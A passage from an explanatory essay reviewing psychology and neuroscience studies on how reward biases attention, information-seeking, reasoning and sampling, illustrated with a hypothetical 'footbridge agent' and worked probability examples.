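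*Reward can modulate attentional capture, independent of top-down set* describes Le Pelley and colleagues' objection that people may have kept noticing red and green simply because they had spent so long looking for them. The best evidence against this comes from a control group of ten people who did the same training for a flat $25 and showed no delay afterwards. Anderson and colleagues also report a linear trend across the three conditions, but when three conditions are evenly spaced, the test for a linear trend compares only the two extremes, so it doesn't show that the high-value color was more distracting than the low-value one.

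*Effects of outcome revaluation on attentional prioritisation of reward-related stimuli* (Le, Watson and Le Pelley, 2024) used a design that avoids the problem. Participants won a lemon or a banana by moving their eyes quickly to a diamond. One fruit was worth 500 points and the other 10. The color of a circle elsewhere on the screen depended on which fruit was available. The circle was never the target, and looking at it canceled the prize. In earlier experiments of this kind, people looked at the circle anyway, and did so more often when the larger prize was available.

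Le and colleagues then told the participants that the fruits had changed in value. For 51 people both were now worth 10 points, and for another 55 both were worth 500. The participants' eye movements didn't adjust to the new values, even in the groups that still saw which fruit they had won. In a second experiment the fruits swapped values. Telling people about the swap did not reverse the pattern, but winning fruits at the new values did. Le and colleagues suggest that people make the effort to retrain their attention only when one outcome is worth more than the other.

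The participants' attention therefore depended on what had been rewarded in the past, even when they knew that the payoffs had changed. If attention weights learning, an agent might keep learning in detail about something that used to matter and neglect something that has recently become important. The 2026 review *Visual attention* describes the influence of value as one of the most intensely studied topics in its field, but these experiments measured eye movements and response times rather than beliefs. They show that reward can direct attention, but not how much this changes what someone believes.

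### Involuntary attention and anxiety

Anderson and colleagues call the attention in their experiment involuntary because it goes against what people are trying to do. Byrnes instead calls attention voluntary if valence controls it and involuntary if something else does, just as talking is voluntary and a muscle spasm isn't. By his definition, attention trained by reward could be voluntary even when the person would rather look elsewhere.

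An itch is a simple case of involuntary attention. A thought about a very itchy arm is unpleasant, so it soon stops. But the itch limits which thoughts can replace it, and the next one is usually about the arm too. Byrnes thinks anxiety works similarly. In his example, a parent whose child hasn't come home by curfew wonders whether the child has been in an accident, then whether they've been arrested, then whether they've been murdered. The parent doesn't want any of this to be true, so wishful thinking can't explain why the thoughts keep coming. In an April 2026 revision, Byrnes compares the process to the reflex that makes people turn toward a loud noise. Each burst of anxiety pulls attention back to the anxious feeling, perhaps several times a second when the anxiety is intense.

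This explains why the parent keeps having the thoughts, but not why they would come to believe them. The formula for outcome-dependent weights suggests how that could happen. Suppose one late night in a thousand ends in harm, and the parent gives each harmful night 50 times the weight of an uneventful one. The parent's probability of harm becomes

(50 × 0.001) / (50 × 0.001 + 1 × 0.999) ≈ 0.048

or nearly one in twenty. Reasoning can go wrong here as well as learning. All the disasters the parent thinks of were already possible before the parent thought of them, so listing five of them is not evidence that any has happened. Someone who judges a danger by how many examples come to mind will still grow more convinced with each one. Meanwhile, the most likely explanation, that the child lost track of time, takes a second to think of and offers nothing further to imagine.

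This kind of anxiety pushes an agent's beliefs toward what it fears and away from what would be rewarding, so it isn't wishful thinking. An unpleasant belief can therefore still be biased. If the footbridge agent is anxious about the colleague's opinion, it may dwell on the doubtful word in her email instead of the kind one, and underestimate her approval even though it badly wants it.

### Beliefs that are pleasant or unpleasant to hold

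Standard economic theory holds that people should never avoid free information, because it can improve their decisions and they can ignore it if it doesn't. This follows only if information matters solely for making decisions. But people also look forward to holidays and dread operations, and those feelings depend on what they believe will happen. Economists who include such feelings in their models speak of belief-based utility.

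Let b be a person's probability of being healthy, and u(b) a measure of how good it feels to have that belief. The value of a medical test is then

practical use + Σ P(result) u(b after result) − u(b)

By the earlier theorem about expected evidence, the average belief after the test must equal the belief before it. If u is a straight line, the feelings therefore cancel out on average, and the only reason to take the test is its practical use. If u is curved, the person also has a reason to seek or avoid the test for its own sake.

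Huntington's disease is a well-known case. Each child of an affected parent has an even chance of inheriting this incurable brain disease. A genetic test can show whether they inherited it, but many people at risk decline the test, a choice that Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey studied in 2013. Suppose someone at risk assigns probability b to not having inherited the disease, and the value of that belief to them is u(b) = √b. Without the test, b is 0.5 and the belief is worth about 0.71. The test would move b to 1 or 0 with equal probability, so the belief would be worth 0.5 on average. This person should decline the test unless the practical use of the result, in planning a career or a family, is worth more than about 0.21. For someone with u(b) = b², the belief would be worth 0.25 without the test and 0.5 on average with it, so they would want the result even if it had no practical use.

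A person who declines the test and stays at 0.5 is ignorant but not deluded. *Attention Utility* (Quispe-Torreblanca, Gathergood and colleagues, 2025) cites the Huntington's research for another possibility, that people form an overly hopeful belief and then avoid information that might contradict it. A person who had somehow come to feel 90% sure of being healthy would have a lot to lose from a test. Avoiding the test would then protect the distorted belief, but something else must have produced it.

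### When investors look at their accounts

Millions of people can check the value of their investments at any time, and their brokers record when they do. *The ostrich effect* (Karlsson, Loewenstein and Seppi, 2009) begins with a model of an investor who has heard that the market rose or fell by an amount p. Her own stocks may have done better or worse than the market, by an amount that averages zero. She can look now or wait and find out later.

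Looking now has two effects. It strengthens her present feeling by a factor of 1 + α, because knowing something for certain has more impact than suspecting it. It also makes her get used to her new level of wealth at once. If she waits, she adjusts more slowly, and a share θ of the gain or loss is left to feel later. In the simplest version of the model, feelings are proportional to gains and losses, and the total over both dates is

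look now: (1 + α)p

wait: p + θp

Looking is therefore worth (α − θ)p more than waiting. If α is 0.5 and θ is 0.2, a 2% rise makes looking worth 0.6 more than waiting, and a 2% fall makes it worth 0.6 less. She should look if the news is good and wait if it is bad. If θ were larger than α, she should do the opposite. Her expectations are accurate in either case, and she eventually learns the full truth, so she controls only when she learns it.

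Karlsson and colleagues tested the prediction on two sets of records. In the Swedish state pension system, a 1% rise in the stock market relative to its average over the previous four days was associated with 120 to 140 more people checking their accounts, a little over 1% of the daily average. At Vanguard, an American investment company, the same rise was associated with 18,000 to 23,000 more logins, about 4% to 6% of the average.

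Trading doesn't seem to explain why Swedish investors logged in more when the market was rising. Karlsson and colleagues knew how many people in Sweden had changed their investments each day. With that number held constant, the correlation between checking and the market was 0.35. With checking held constant, the correlation between trading and the market was only 0.04. They couldn't rule out that the news media talk more about the market when it is rising. They knew of no evidence for this, and if the media do, it might be because their audience prefers good news.

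Sicherman, Loewenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Financial Attention*, found that logins by individual Vanguard investors in 2007 and 2008 fell by 9.5% after market declines. Investors who logged in less after declines in the first year tended to do so again in the second. People who held only bonds logged in more when the stock market was down. Sicherman and colleagues regard this as strong evidence that feelings are involved, since a fall in stocks is no loss to someone who doesn't own any and may remind them that they chose well. The bond owners could also have been considering whether to buy stocks while they were cheap. The effect does not appear in every sample. Sicherman and colleagues mention a smaller study of survey respondents, by Gherzi and others, with mixed results.

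Some investors may benefit from not checking their portfolios. Those who avoided looking traded less when markets were falling, which could have kept them from selling in a panic. An agent that would misuse information can make better decisions without it.

### Looking again at what one already knows

In the model of Karlsson and colleagues, a login brings news. Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues tested whether people also like to look at good news they already have. Using records from Barclays Stockbroking in the United Kingdom, they found that investors logged in more often when a stock they had recently bought was in profit. This was also true when the markets were closed. Among people who logged in on a Saturday, those whose new stock had made a gain on Friday were more likely to log in again on Sunday, when its price couldn't have changed.

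They also emailed investors a summary of how one of their stocks had performed, then offered them money to complete a survey about it. People whose stock had gained were 20.8% more likely to complete the survey than those whose stock had lost. In a second experiment, doubling the payment affected participation less than whether the stock was up or down. In a third, promising new information about the stock had little effect. The researchers did not assign gains and losses at random, so investors whose stock had gained may have differed in other ways from those whose stock had lost. Still, the results are hard to explain by a desire to learn.

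Not looking at a loss that one already knows about doesn't have to make one's beliefs less accurate, but it can lead one to neglect other things. Investors with a loss on a new stock logged in less, so they also traded their other stocks less.

Repeated looking could distort beliefs if the learner treats each look as fresh evidence. Suppose the footbridge agent reads every disapproving email once and every approving email four times, and its world model learns a little from each reading. Rereading then works just like a weight of 4 on approval. If the colleague approves of one design in five, the agent's belief will settle at

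(4 × 0.2) / (4 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.8) = 0.5

An ideal Bayesian would learn nothing from reading the same information a second time, but an agent that is not ideal can take in everything once and become biased later by rereading what it liked. This does not require the agent to ignore bad news, which it would have to recognize first. The investor studies do not show whether this happens, because nobody measured what the investors believed their stocks were worth.

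### Paying to know and paying not to know

In a study by Caroline Charpentier and colleagues, which Medical Xpress reported in *How your brain decides between knowledge and ignorance* (2018), 62 people chose whether to learn the results of lotteries. They received their winnings from all the lotteries at the end whether or not they had looked, so they had no practical reason to look. People would pay to learn the results of lotteries they would probably win, and to avoid learning the results of ones they would probably lose.

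Charpentier and colleagues scanned 36 of the participants. The chance to learn about a good lottery, but not a bad one, produced activity in the nucleus accumbens and the ventral tegmental area, parts of the brain's reward system, that resembled the response to a material reward. This activity predicted people's choices and was separate from the response to winning or losing. Charpentier considers the results consistent with the theory that "beliefs have utility in and of themselves". Another area, the orbitofrontal cortex, responded to the chance to find out whether the news was likely to be good or bad.

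Vellani, de Vries and colleagues (2020), in *A selective effect of dopamine on information-seeking*, give an idea of how large the preference for good news is. They had 232 people invest in an imaginary stock market. On each of 200 trials, participants saw the market rise or fall, rated what had probably happened to their own stocks, and then bid up to 99 pence either to see the value of their stocks or to keep it hidden. Participants could not use the information. Half had taken L-DOPA, a drug that increases dopamine, and half had taken a placebo.

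The placebo group paid to see the value on an average of 71 trials, paid to keep it hidden on 28, and offered nothing on 94. They valued information more when the market was up than when it was down, but only by about 2 pence on average. Under L-DOPA the difference was less than half a penny, which Vellani and colleagues could not distinguish from zero. The drug seems to have made people more willing to learn about large losses.

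L-DOPA changed what people wanted to know but not how they thought their stocks had done, as one would predict if reward and belief were separate. This isn't a strong test, though, because past results had no bearing on future ones, so participants had little to learn from the information they bought.

### Curiosity

The placebo group paid to know about two and a half times as often as they paid not to know. Something besides the pleasure of good news must make people look. One candidate is curiosity, which rewards an agent for reducing its uncertainty, whatever it finds out. For a belief with probability b, the usual measure of uncertainty, in bits, is

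H(b) = −b log₂ b − (1 − b) log₂(1 − b)

H is 1 when b is 0.5 and 0 when the agent is certain. A curious agent gets an extra reward of c × (the expected fall in H) for consulting a source, where c is the strength of its curiosity.

Consider the earlier choice between the flatterer and the frank critic. An agent that received a reward of 1 whenever it thought its design was probably good could expect 0.9 from the flatterer and 0.5 from the critic. But the critic would remove the whole bit of uncertainty, while the flatterer would remove only about 0.11. With curiosity, the agent prefers the frank critic if

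0.5 + 1.00c > 0.9 + 0.11c

which is true when c is greater than about 0.45. So curiosity can outweigh the attraction of flattery without making criticism any more pleasant.

Animals of many species will make sacrifices to satisfy their curiosity. *When knowledge hurts* cites experiments in which monkeys gave up part of an expected reward to learn its size in advance, and similar preferences in starlings and pigeons. Its full title states that people will accept pain in exchange for information they can't use. In *Neural circuitry of information seeking*, Bromberg-Martin and Monosov (2020) conclude that people and animals often behave as if information were valuable in its own right. According to *From situational interest and state curiosity to personal interest*, a 2025 review, repeated rewarding experiences of learning about a subject can turn a passing curiosity into a lasting interest.

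Some of what looks like curiosity may be a desire for good news. *The neural encoding of information prediction errors during non-instrumental information seeking* describes two explanations of why animals want to know the outcome of a lottery early. In the first, they find it rewarding to resolve uncertainty. In the second, from Iigaya and colleagues, they enjoy anticipating a win and dread a loss, and the surprise of finding out intensifies these feelings, so knowledge need not be rewarding in itself. If the second explanation is right, the same animals should lose interest when the news is likely to be bad, and curiosity would do little to counteract wishful thinking.

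The best evidence suggests that people seek information both to reduce uncertainty and to get good news. In *Neurocomputational mechanisms underlying the subjective value of information*, people decided how much physical effort to make to learn a lottery result in advance. The chance of winning varied, so the researchers could separate uncertainty from the expected quality of the news. A lottery with a 10% chance of winning is as uncertain as one with a 90% chance, but much less promising. The model that best fitted people's choices included both a value for reducing uncertainty and an extra value for good news over bad. *Uncertainty modulates visual maps during noninstrumental information demand* makes the same distinction, and points out that only the motive to reduce uncertainty improves people's predictions in an unbiased way.

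Curiosity doesn't always lead people to the information they need. Sharot and Sunstein argue that people sometimes seek too much information as well as too little. What an agent seeks also depends on how it is rewarded. An agent rewarded for being surprised might never leave a screen of random static, because it would keep making prediction errors there. An agent rewarded for improving its predictions would stop watching the static because it couldn't learn to predict it, but it might still prefer an easy puzzle to a difficult question about its own work.

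Resolving confusion is also rewarding, and this can work against accuracy. Evidence that contradicts a familiar belief creates confusion before it resolves any. According to Byrnes, people don't want to doubt what they already think partly because being confused is unpleasant and rebuilding their understanding takes effort. They can avoid both the confusion and the effort by not looking at the evidence.

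Curiosity also depends on the agent knowing that it is uncertain. After praise from three flatterers, the naive listener in the earlier example is 98% sure that a bad design is good. The listener now expects only about 0.11 bits of information from the frank critic, compared with 1 bit at the start. It is therefore no longer curious enough to ask the critic, even though it has more to learn from the answer than it did before the flattery.

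## Choosing what to think about and when to stop

An agent can also change its beliefs without new data by thinking about the data it already has. The footbridge agent has read "Thanks, got it" and wonders what the colleague meant. An ideal Bayesian would have weighed every explanation as soon as the message arrived, but a real agent has to think of them one at a time. Each explanation it finds, or fails to find, affects its beliefs much as new evidence would. Reward can influence which explanations the agent looks for and when it stops looking.

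### Searching for a wanted ending

Byrnes gives the example of someone who wants to eat a coconut but doesn't know how to open it. They keep the end of a plan in mind, "and then the coconut is open", and look for a beginning that would make the whole plan plausible according to their world model. They may reject several beginnings before they find a good one.

What keeps them going, in Byrnes's account, is that valences roughly add up:

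valence of the thought = valence of the ending + valence of the step

If an open coconut is worth +3 and considering another tool is worth −1 because it takes effort, then every thought during the search has a valence of +2, so the person keeps searching.

Now suppose a designer tries to work out how a new widget might fail. The ending, "and then the widget will fail", is worth −3, because a flaw would be embarrassing and would mean a lot more work. With the same effort, every thought during the search has a valence of −4. The designer will probably avoid the question, or give up at the first excuse. (Organizations sometimes give this job to people who want the plan to fail.)

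Reward hasn't changed the designer's world model here. If they came across a flaw, they would believe in it. The trouble comes from what they conclude when they don't find one. Suppose that, if there is a flaw, each minute of thought has a 10% chance of revealing it, and that after each unsuccessful minute the designer continues with probability c. The chance of ever finding the flaw is

F = 0.1 / (1 − 0.9c)

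If c is 0.95, as it might be for a search they enjoy, F is 0.69. If c is 0.6, F is only 0.22. A designer who starts with even odds of a flaw, searches in the second way and finds nothing should still give a flaw a probability of

0.78 / (0.78 + 1) ≈ 0.44

If the designer assumes they searched as hard as they would have for a way into a coconut, they will put it at 0.24. This is selection neglect again, but the designer misjudges their own search instead of someone else's testimony.

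Byrnes offers this as one way the process could work, but doesn't test it. Some readers replied that their minds are very good at imagining what might go wrong. He attributes much of that to anxiety, which in his view holds attention on a subject whatever its valence. That may be true, but it makes the model hard to refute, because valence can explain why someone gives up early on an unwelcome question and anxiety can explain why they can't stop thinking about it. A fair test would have to measure anxiety separately.

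### When doubting is unpleasant

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and interpret evidence in ways that support what one already believes. In Byrnes's model, it arises when the thought of doubting a belief has negative valence, for example because giving up the belief might mean losing friends' respect or no longer seeing oneself as an expert.

People learn from experience that giving a fair hearing to a good argument against their view sometimes makes them doubt the view. When they consider reading such an argument, they foresee the doubt, and reading becomes unappealing before they start. They may sincerely wish they were more open-minded, but that wish is a separate thought with its own valence, and it may not be strong enough to make them read the argument.

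Confirmation bias can work against wishful thinking. Suppose the footbridge agent has told everyone for years that the colleague is impossible to please. It would love to learn that she admires the bridge, but it would hate to admit that it was wrong about her. If its reluctance to admit the mistake is stronger, the agent will avoid thinking hard about signs of her approval and stay too pessimistic about her opinion.

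In a review of research on motivated reasoning, Kunda (1990) argues that people who want a particular conclusion choose the beliefs and strategies that seem most likely to lead to it. People who want to be accurate choose the ones that seem most appropriate, work harder, and process the information more deeply. This is consistent with Byrnes's view that desire affects the conclusion through the choice of mental steps. It also suggests that a desire for accuracy works the same way, so reward need not make reasoning worse.

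### Which possibilities come to mind

An agent can't weigh an explanation it hasn't thought of. Dasgupta, Schulz and Gershman point out in *Where do hypotheses come from?* that people reason almost as Bayes' rule requires when an experimenter gives them the hypotheses, but make systematic errors when they have to generate the hypotheses themselves. They attribute these errors to mental shortcuts for approximating Bayes' rule. Such shortcuts would cause errors even in someone with no stake in the answer.

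Reward could make such errors worse. Suppose four explanations for the colleague's curt reply are equally likely: she was busy, she was typing on her phone, she thinks the bridge is ugly, or she thinks it is unsafe. The agent should give the two innocent explanations a combined probability of 0.5. If it thinks of both innocent explanations but stops after only one of the unwelcome ones, and divides its confidence equally among the three, it will give the innocent ones 0.67.

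The order in which explanations occur to someone also matters. *AI interventions as hypothesis cues*, a 2026 article, reports that research on diagnosis has found that people's first hypotheses affect which evidence they look for and how they interpret it. An agent that starts with a pleasant explanation may therefore collect evidence that fits it.

In *What Comes to Mind?*, Bear, Bensinger and colleagues (2018) tested whether people tend to think of good things first. They invented a hobby called "flubbing" and showed 400 people how many minutes each of 100 others had spent on it in the past week, with a health grade for each amount. Some participants read that doctors recommend as much flubbing as possible, and others read that more than a few minutes a week is dangerous. The researchers then asked for the first number of minutes that came to mind. The answers averaged 60 minutes when flubbing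 was healthy and 34 when it was harmful, although both groups had seen the same amounts.

The model that best fitted the answers was, apart from a small constant,

P(amount comes to mind) ∝ frequency × goodness

This has the same form as the reward-tilted belief described earlier, with goodness in place of reward. An amount had to be both common and good to come to mind easily. A model that added frequency and goodness fit the data less well, even though it had two more adjustable parameters.

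People's beliefs showed a smaller tilt. When Bear and colleagues asked for the average amount of flubbing, the answers were 49 minutes in the healthy condition and 41 in the harmful one. The gap was about 9 minutes, down from about 27. Even that may overstate the effect on belief, because participants gave this estimate just after naming the first number that came to mind, which could have influenced it.

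Past rewards also affect which actions people consider. *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*, by Morris, Phillips and colleagues, reports nine experiments. In one, people imagined they had just had dental surgery and were given 30 seconds to choose a dinner to cook, avoiding anything moist, chewy or full of seeds. They then listed every food they had considered, including those they had rejected at once, and rated how much they generally liked each one and how well it suited the situation. Of these foods, 66% were rated above the midpoint of the scale for general liking and 13% below it. For suitability, 49% were above the midpoint and 33% below.

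Morris and colleagues conclude that people produce a short list of options using stored estimates of value, averaged over past experience, and then choose from it by thinking about the present situation. In their simulations, this saved a lot of effort and made choices only slightly worse. An agent with 1,000 possible actions usually did best by considering between 2 and 12 of them. But people reported their thoughts from memory, and may have forgotten some of the foods they dismissed.

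An agent can choose its actions but not their outcomes, so it makes more sense to think first of actions that usually turn out well than to think first of good outcomes. *Generated outcomes in risky choice reveal biased sampling and sequential dependencies*, published in 2026, reports two experiments in which people listed possible outcomes before making a risky choice. They named rare events too often and common ones too rarely, but showed no bias toward outcomes of higher or lower value. So the evidence that reward affects which options people consider is stronger than the evidence that it affects which facts they consider possible.

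### Useful memories and pleasant ones

In Byrnes's model, a thought survives if it seems good. The neuroscientists Marcelo Mattar and Nathaniel Daw proposed in 2018 that the brain selects memories by how useful it would be to revisit them. When a rat explores, neurons in its hippocampus, a structure involved in memory, fire at particular places. When the rat pauses or sleeps, the same neurons often fire in sequence again, tracing a route through places where the rat isn't. Neuroscientists call this replay. In Mattar and Daw's theory, each replayed step updates the animal's estimate of how much reward an action leads to. *Exploring replay* (2025) sets out their rule for which step should come next, which amounts to choosing the one with the highest

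usefulness = gain × need

Gain is the extra reward the animal would get on each future visit to a place because the update changes what it does there. Need is the number of visits it expects to make, with later visits counting for less.

Suppose the footbridge agent has two ways of presenting a design. It thinks the first is worth 5 and the second 3, so it always uses the first. A memory that would raise its estimate of the first to 6 has no gain, because the agent would still use the first. A memory that would lower that estimate to 1 would make the agent switch, and it would then get 3 each time instead of 1, a gain of 2. If the agent expects four more presentations, the memory's usefulness is 8, ignoring the discount for later ones.

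An agent that followed this rule would often revisit the failures of its favorite plan. Under Byrnes's rule, memories of those failures might have negative valence, and the agent would then stop thinking about them. Both rules use reward to direct thought, but only Byrnes's favors comfortable thoughts.

There is some evidence that brains revisit bad options. In one experiment that Mattar and Daw cite, rats that had received a shock at the end of a track replayed the route to that spot, although they no longer went there. *Optimism and pessimism in optimised replay* (Antonov, Gagne and colleagues, 2022) examines a similar result in people, from an experiment by Eran Eldar and colleagues. Volunteers moved between images worth different numbers of points while a scanner measured their brains' magnetic fields. Those who planned most flexibly tended to replay moves that had turned out badly, and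 afterwards they chose those moves less often.

Antonov and colleagues attribute the result to forgetting. In their model, the estimated value of every move drifts toward the average reward as memory fades, so bad moves gradually come to look better than they are. Experience keeps the estimates for good moves accurate because people make those moves often, but they rarely make bad moves and need replay to remind them how bad those moves are. The model's agent judges which memories are useful by its own imperfect picture of the task, so when it has forgotten too much, a replay it expects to help can make its choices worse.

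Replay probably does more than help with the next choice. In *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that people replayed possible future paths more strongly before a choice when planning was more beneficial. After learning the result, they replayed paths they had visited less often in the recent past, apparently to keep the memories from fading.

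Zhou, Kahana and Schapiro (2026), in *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation*, argue that replay involves no calculations of value. They object that a brain can't determine how much a replay will improve its behavior before the replay happens. (Mattar and Daw had said they were describing which memories would be best to revisit, not how the brain finds them.) In Zhou and colleagues' model, the brain links each experience to its context, and during rest the context brings back the experience, which brings back more context. The brain forms these links faster for experiences that stand out, including rewarding ones. Reward therefore influences replay by strengthening the memory, whether or not replaying it would improve behavior.

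Neither theory describes the deliberate search for a flaw in a widget, which can take a whole afternoon. But they show that reward can direct thinking in ways other than Byrnes's rule, and that a brain might select its rapid replays by usefulness and its slower, conscious thoughts by valence.

### Different standards for good and bad news

A person looking for a house views one, then another, and at some point decides that they have seen enough. Read the Sequences, a website of essays by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, uses this example to point out that people making real decisions must choose when to stop gathering evidence, while in many experiments they receive all of it at once.

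Reward can influence that choice. Suppose the footbridge agent asks one reviewer after another whether its design is good. It can keep a running total of the evidence e₁, e₂ and so on, called the log-likelihood ratio:

L = Σ ln[ P(eᵢ | good) / P(eᵢ | bad) ]

If the agent starts from even odds, L begins at 0, and the odds that the design is good are always e^L to 1. Suppose the agent accepts that the design is good once the odds reach 3 to 1 (L = 1.10), but accepts that it is bad only once they reach 9 to 1 against (L = −2.20). On this scale, the agent needs twice as much evidence to accept that the design is bad as to accept that it is good.

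If each reviewer is right 75% of the time, a favorable opinion multiplies the odds that the design is good by 3, and an unfavorable one divides them by 3. The agent will therefore stop if the first reviewer likes the design. If the first reviewer dislikes it, the agent asks a second. It stops if the second also dislikes the design, but a favorable opinion brings the odds back to even, and the agent asks a third reviewer.

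By the earlier theorem, the agent's final beliefs must average 0.5, the belief it started with. If g is the probability that it ends with good news,

0.75g + 0.10(1 − g) = 0.5

g = 0.40 / 0.65 ≈ 0.62

So 62% of cases end in good news, although only half of the designs are good. A quarter of those verdicts are wrong, so accepted bad designs make up about 15% of all designs. Since half of all designs are bad, the agent accepts 31% of the bad ones. By the same reasoning, it rejects only 8% of the good ones.

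The agent's beliefs are still accurate in the sense that its confidence matches how often it is right. It is right 75% of the time when it accepts a design with 75% confidence, and 90% of the time when it rejects one with 90% confidence. Requiring stronger evidence to reject a design than to accept one may even be sensible, if throwing away a good design is much worse than working a little longer on a bad one.

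Harm begins when the agent remembers only that it has settled the question. Suppose it records each design as "good" or "bad" and later treats these verdicts as certain. Its average confidence that a design is good rises from 0.5 to 0.62, and it has four times as many bad designs recorded as good as good designs recorded as bad. The error also grows when the agent builds on several verdicts at once. If a bridge has four parts and the agent has separately accepted each one at 75%, the probability that all four are sound is

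0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32

assuming that their faults are independent. An agent that remembers the probabilities will ask for more reviews before it builds anything. An agent that remembers four settled questions will start building.

### Test strips and factories

In 1992, the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez published experiments on whether people apply different standards to conclusions they like and conclusions they don't. In one, which Decision Science News describes in *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*, they told people that they were being tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each person put saliva on a paper strip and waited to see whether it changed color. Some were told that a change meant they were healthy, and others that it meant they had the deficiency. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed. People for whom this was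 bad news waited longer before accepting the result and were more likely to repeat the test.

In another experiment, people judged a student's intelligence by turning over cards with mostly unflattering information about him. According to Decision Science News, those who liked the student kept turning over cards, hoping to find something nice to say, while those who disliked him stopped after a few.

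The medical result can be explained without wishful thinking, because most people have good reason to think they don't have a rare disease. If one person in a hundred has it and a test is right 90% of the time, someone who tests positive has only about an 8% chance of being ill, and should ask for another test however they feel about the disease. To rule this explanation out, an experiment needs to make the good and bad conclusions equally likely at the start.

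Gesiarz, Cahill and Sharot (2019), in *Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation*, did this with a game about factories. On each of 80 rounds, participants watched televisions and telephones go by on a conveyor belt and had to decide which kind of factory they were in. A television factory produced 60% televisions and 40% telephones, and a telephone factory the reverse. The two kinds of factory were equally likely, and participants could watch for as long as they liked. They won points for a correct answer and lost points for a wrong one.

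Each participant had also "invested" in one kind of factory. Whatever they answered, they won points whenever they were in that kind and lost points whenever they were in the other. So they had a reason to hope they were in one kind, but no reason to say so unless they believed it. The researchers checked that participants understood this.

The 84 people in the analysis said they were in the desirable factory 53.7% of the time, more often than they really were. They misjudged 31% of the undesirable factories and 25% of the desirable ones. They also watched fewer items before giving the answer they wanted, and needed a smaller share of those items to support it. A second study with 92 people showed the same pattern.

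These biases are much milder than the footbridge agent's. If the two kinds of factory were equally common, the error rates imply that people were right about 71% of the time when they gave the desirable answer and 74% when they gave the undesirable one. That corresponds to stopping at odds of about 2.4 to 1 for good news and 2.8 to 1 for bad. Gesiarz and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between desirable and undesirable answers.

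They also fitted a drift diffusion model, the kind used in the experiment on faces and scenes, to find the source of the bias. The best version included two biases. First, people started slightly closer to the desirable answer, at 0.512 of the way from one threshold to the other, where 0.5 would be neutral. The footbridge agent, which starts at 0 between −2.20 and 1.10, would be at 0.67. Second, people accumulated evidence faster when they were in the desirable factory, which Gesiarz and colleagues interpret as giving desirable items more weight. The first bias appeared in 62% of participants and the second in 87%.

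The second bias, giving favorable items too much weight, is worse for the accuracy of beliefs. People with this bias have the wrong odds at every moment, and may drift further from the truth the longer they watch. Someone who only stops early on good news can still know how strong their evidence is, and any more they see will tend to correct them. Gesiarz and colleagues suggest that attention or memory might cause the overweighting, for example if people noticed the desirable objects more or remembered them longer.

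However, the participants only named a factory and never said how confident they were, so the experiment can't show whether they knew that their evidence for the desirable answer was weaker. The fitted drift suggests that many of them didn't, but a more direct test would be to ask people for a probability when they stop and compare it with how often they are right.

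## Actions that leave mistaken beliefs uncorrected

The people in the factory game could watch the conveyor belt for as long as they liked, whatever they thought of the items on it. The footbridge agent learns what a colleague thinks only by showing her its work, and it chooses reviewers by how much approval it expects from them. If it wrongly expects her to approve, it will show her a design and discover the mistake, but if it wrongly expects her to disapprove, it will go to someone else and the mistake will remain. Choosing actions by reward therefore often makes beliefs too pessimistic, which is the opposite of wishful thinking.

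### The hot stove effect

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and would never sit on one again, hot or cold. They proposed it as a reason people and organizations seem averse to risk and resistant to change, even if they aren't so by nature.

Suppose a colleague's reaction to the agent's work is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so the true average is 0. The agent meets her once and returns for a second and final meeting only if the first reaction was good. It estimates her average reaction as the average of the reactions it has seen.

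| First reaction | Second reaction | Probability | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | none | 1/2 | −1 |
| +1 | −1 | 1/4 | 0 |
| +1 | +1 | 1/4 | +1 |

The average estimate is −0.5 + 0 + 0.25 = −0.25. The agent recorded every reaction correctly and weighted them equally. A second meeting may correct a first impression, but it happens only if that impression was lucky.

Allowing more meetings makes this worse. Suppose the agent keeps going back as long as its average is zero or higher. The average is certain to fall below zero eventually, just as someone betting on a fair coin is certain to be behind at some point. The agent then leaves for good, and on average its estimate when it leaves is 1 − π/2, or about −0.57.

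People can rarely avoid each other so completely, but *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) showed that the bias remains when a bad impression only reduces the number of later encounters. In the paper's main example, a learner observes two payoffs from a source with a true mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The learner then takes ten more samples if the average of those two is positive, and one more if it is negative. The expected average of all of a learner's samples is −0.141, and 59% of learners end up with a negative average.

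New data dilute a good start more than a bad one. A learner whose first two payoffs average +1 can expect a final average of 2/12, or about 0.17, after ten more payoffs that are expected to sum to zero. A learner whose first two payoffs average −1 can expect a final average of −2/3, because only one more payoff follows.

Denrell proved that this pessimistic bias arises with any distribution of payoffs, as long as a higher first average always leads to a larger second sample. It also arises when a learner gives recent payoffs more weight, which is closer to how a network learns in small steps. The bias grows with the noise in the payoffs and fades as samples accumulate. It reverses if bad results lead to more sampling, so an agent that asks many follow-up questions after criticism but few after praise would tend to become too optimistic.

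### Why most Bayesians end up pessimistic

Even an ideal Bayesian is not necessarily immune. Denrell confirms that its beliefs stay the same on average however it samples, but most of the individual beliefs can still fall below that average.

Suppose the footbridge agent initially considers every approval rate from 0 to 1 equally likely for a new colleague. After *a* approvals in *n* replies, Bayes' rule gives a probability of (*a* + 1)/(*n* + 2) that she will approve next time. As before, the agent goes back to her only if she approves, and it meets her at most twice.

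- With probability 1/2 she disapproves at once, and the agent's belief is 1/3.
- With probability 1/6 she approves and then disapproves, and its belief is 1/2.
- With probability 1/3 she approves twice, and its belief is 3/4.

The average belief is still 1/2, but across many new colleagues the agent becomes pessimistic about half and optimistic about only a third. The pessimistic beliefs are milder because they rest on less evidence. Denrell simulated Bayesian learners who followed the same sampling rule, taking either ten more samples or one more, and who knew that half of the true means were positive. Even so, 53% ended with a negative belief when the noise was modest, and 58% did when it was larger.

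None of these learners has made an error. Of the colleagues the agent gives a 1/3 probability of approving next time, a third will approve. The agent would commit an error called selection neglect if it tallied its estimates and concluded that more of its colleagues dislike its work than like it.

Denrell cautions outside observers against inferring motivated reasoning from a biased belief alone. A firm that underrates a university's graduates may simply have hired fewer of them after a bad experience.

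### Sampling, stopping and choosing

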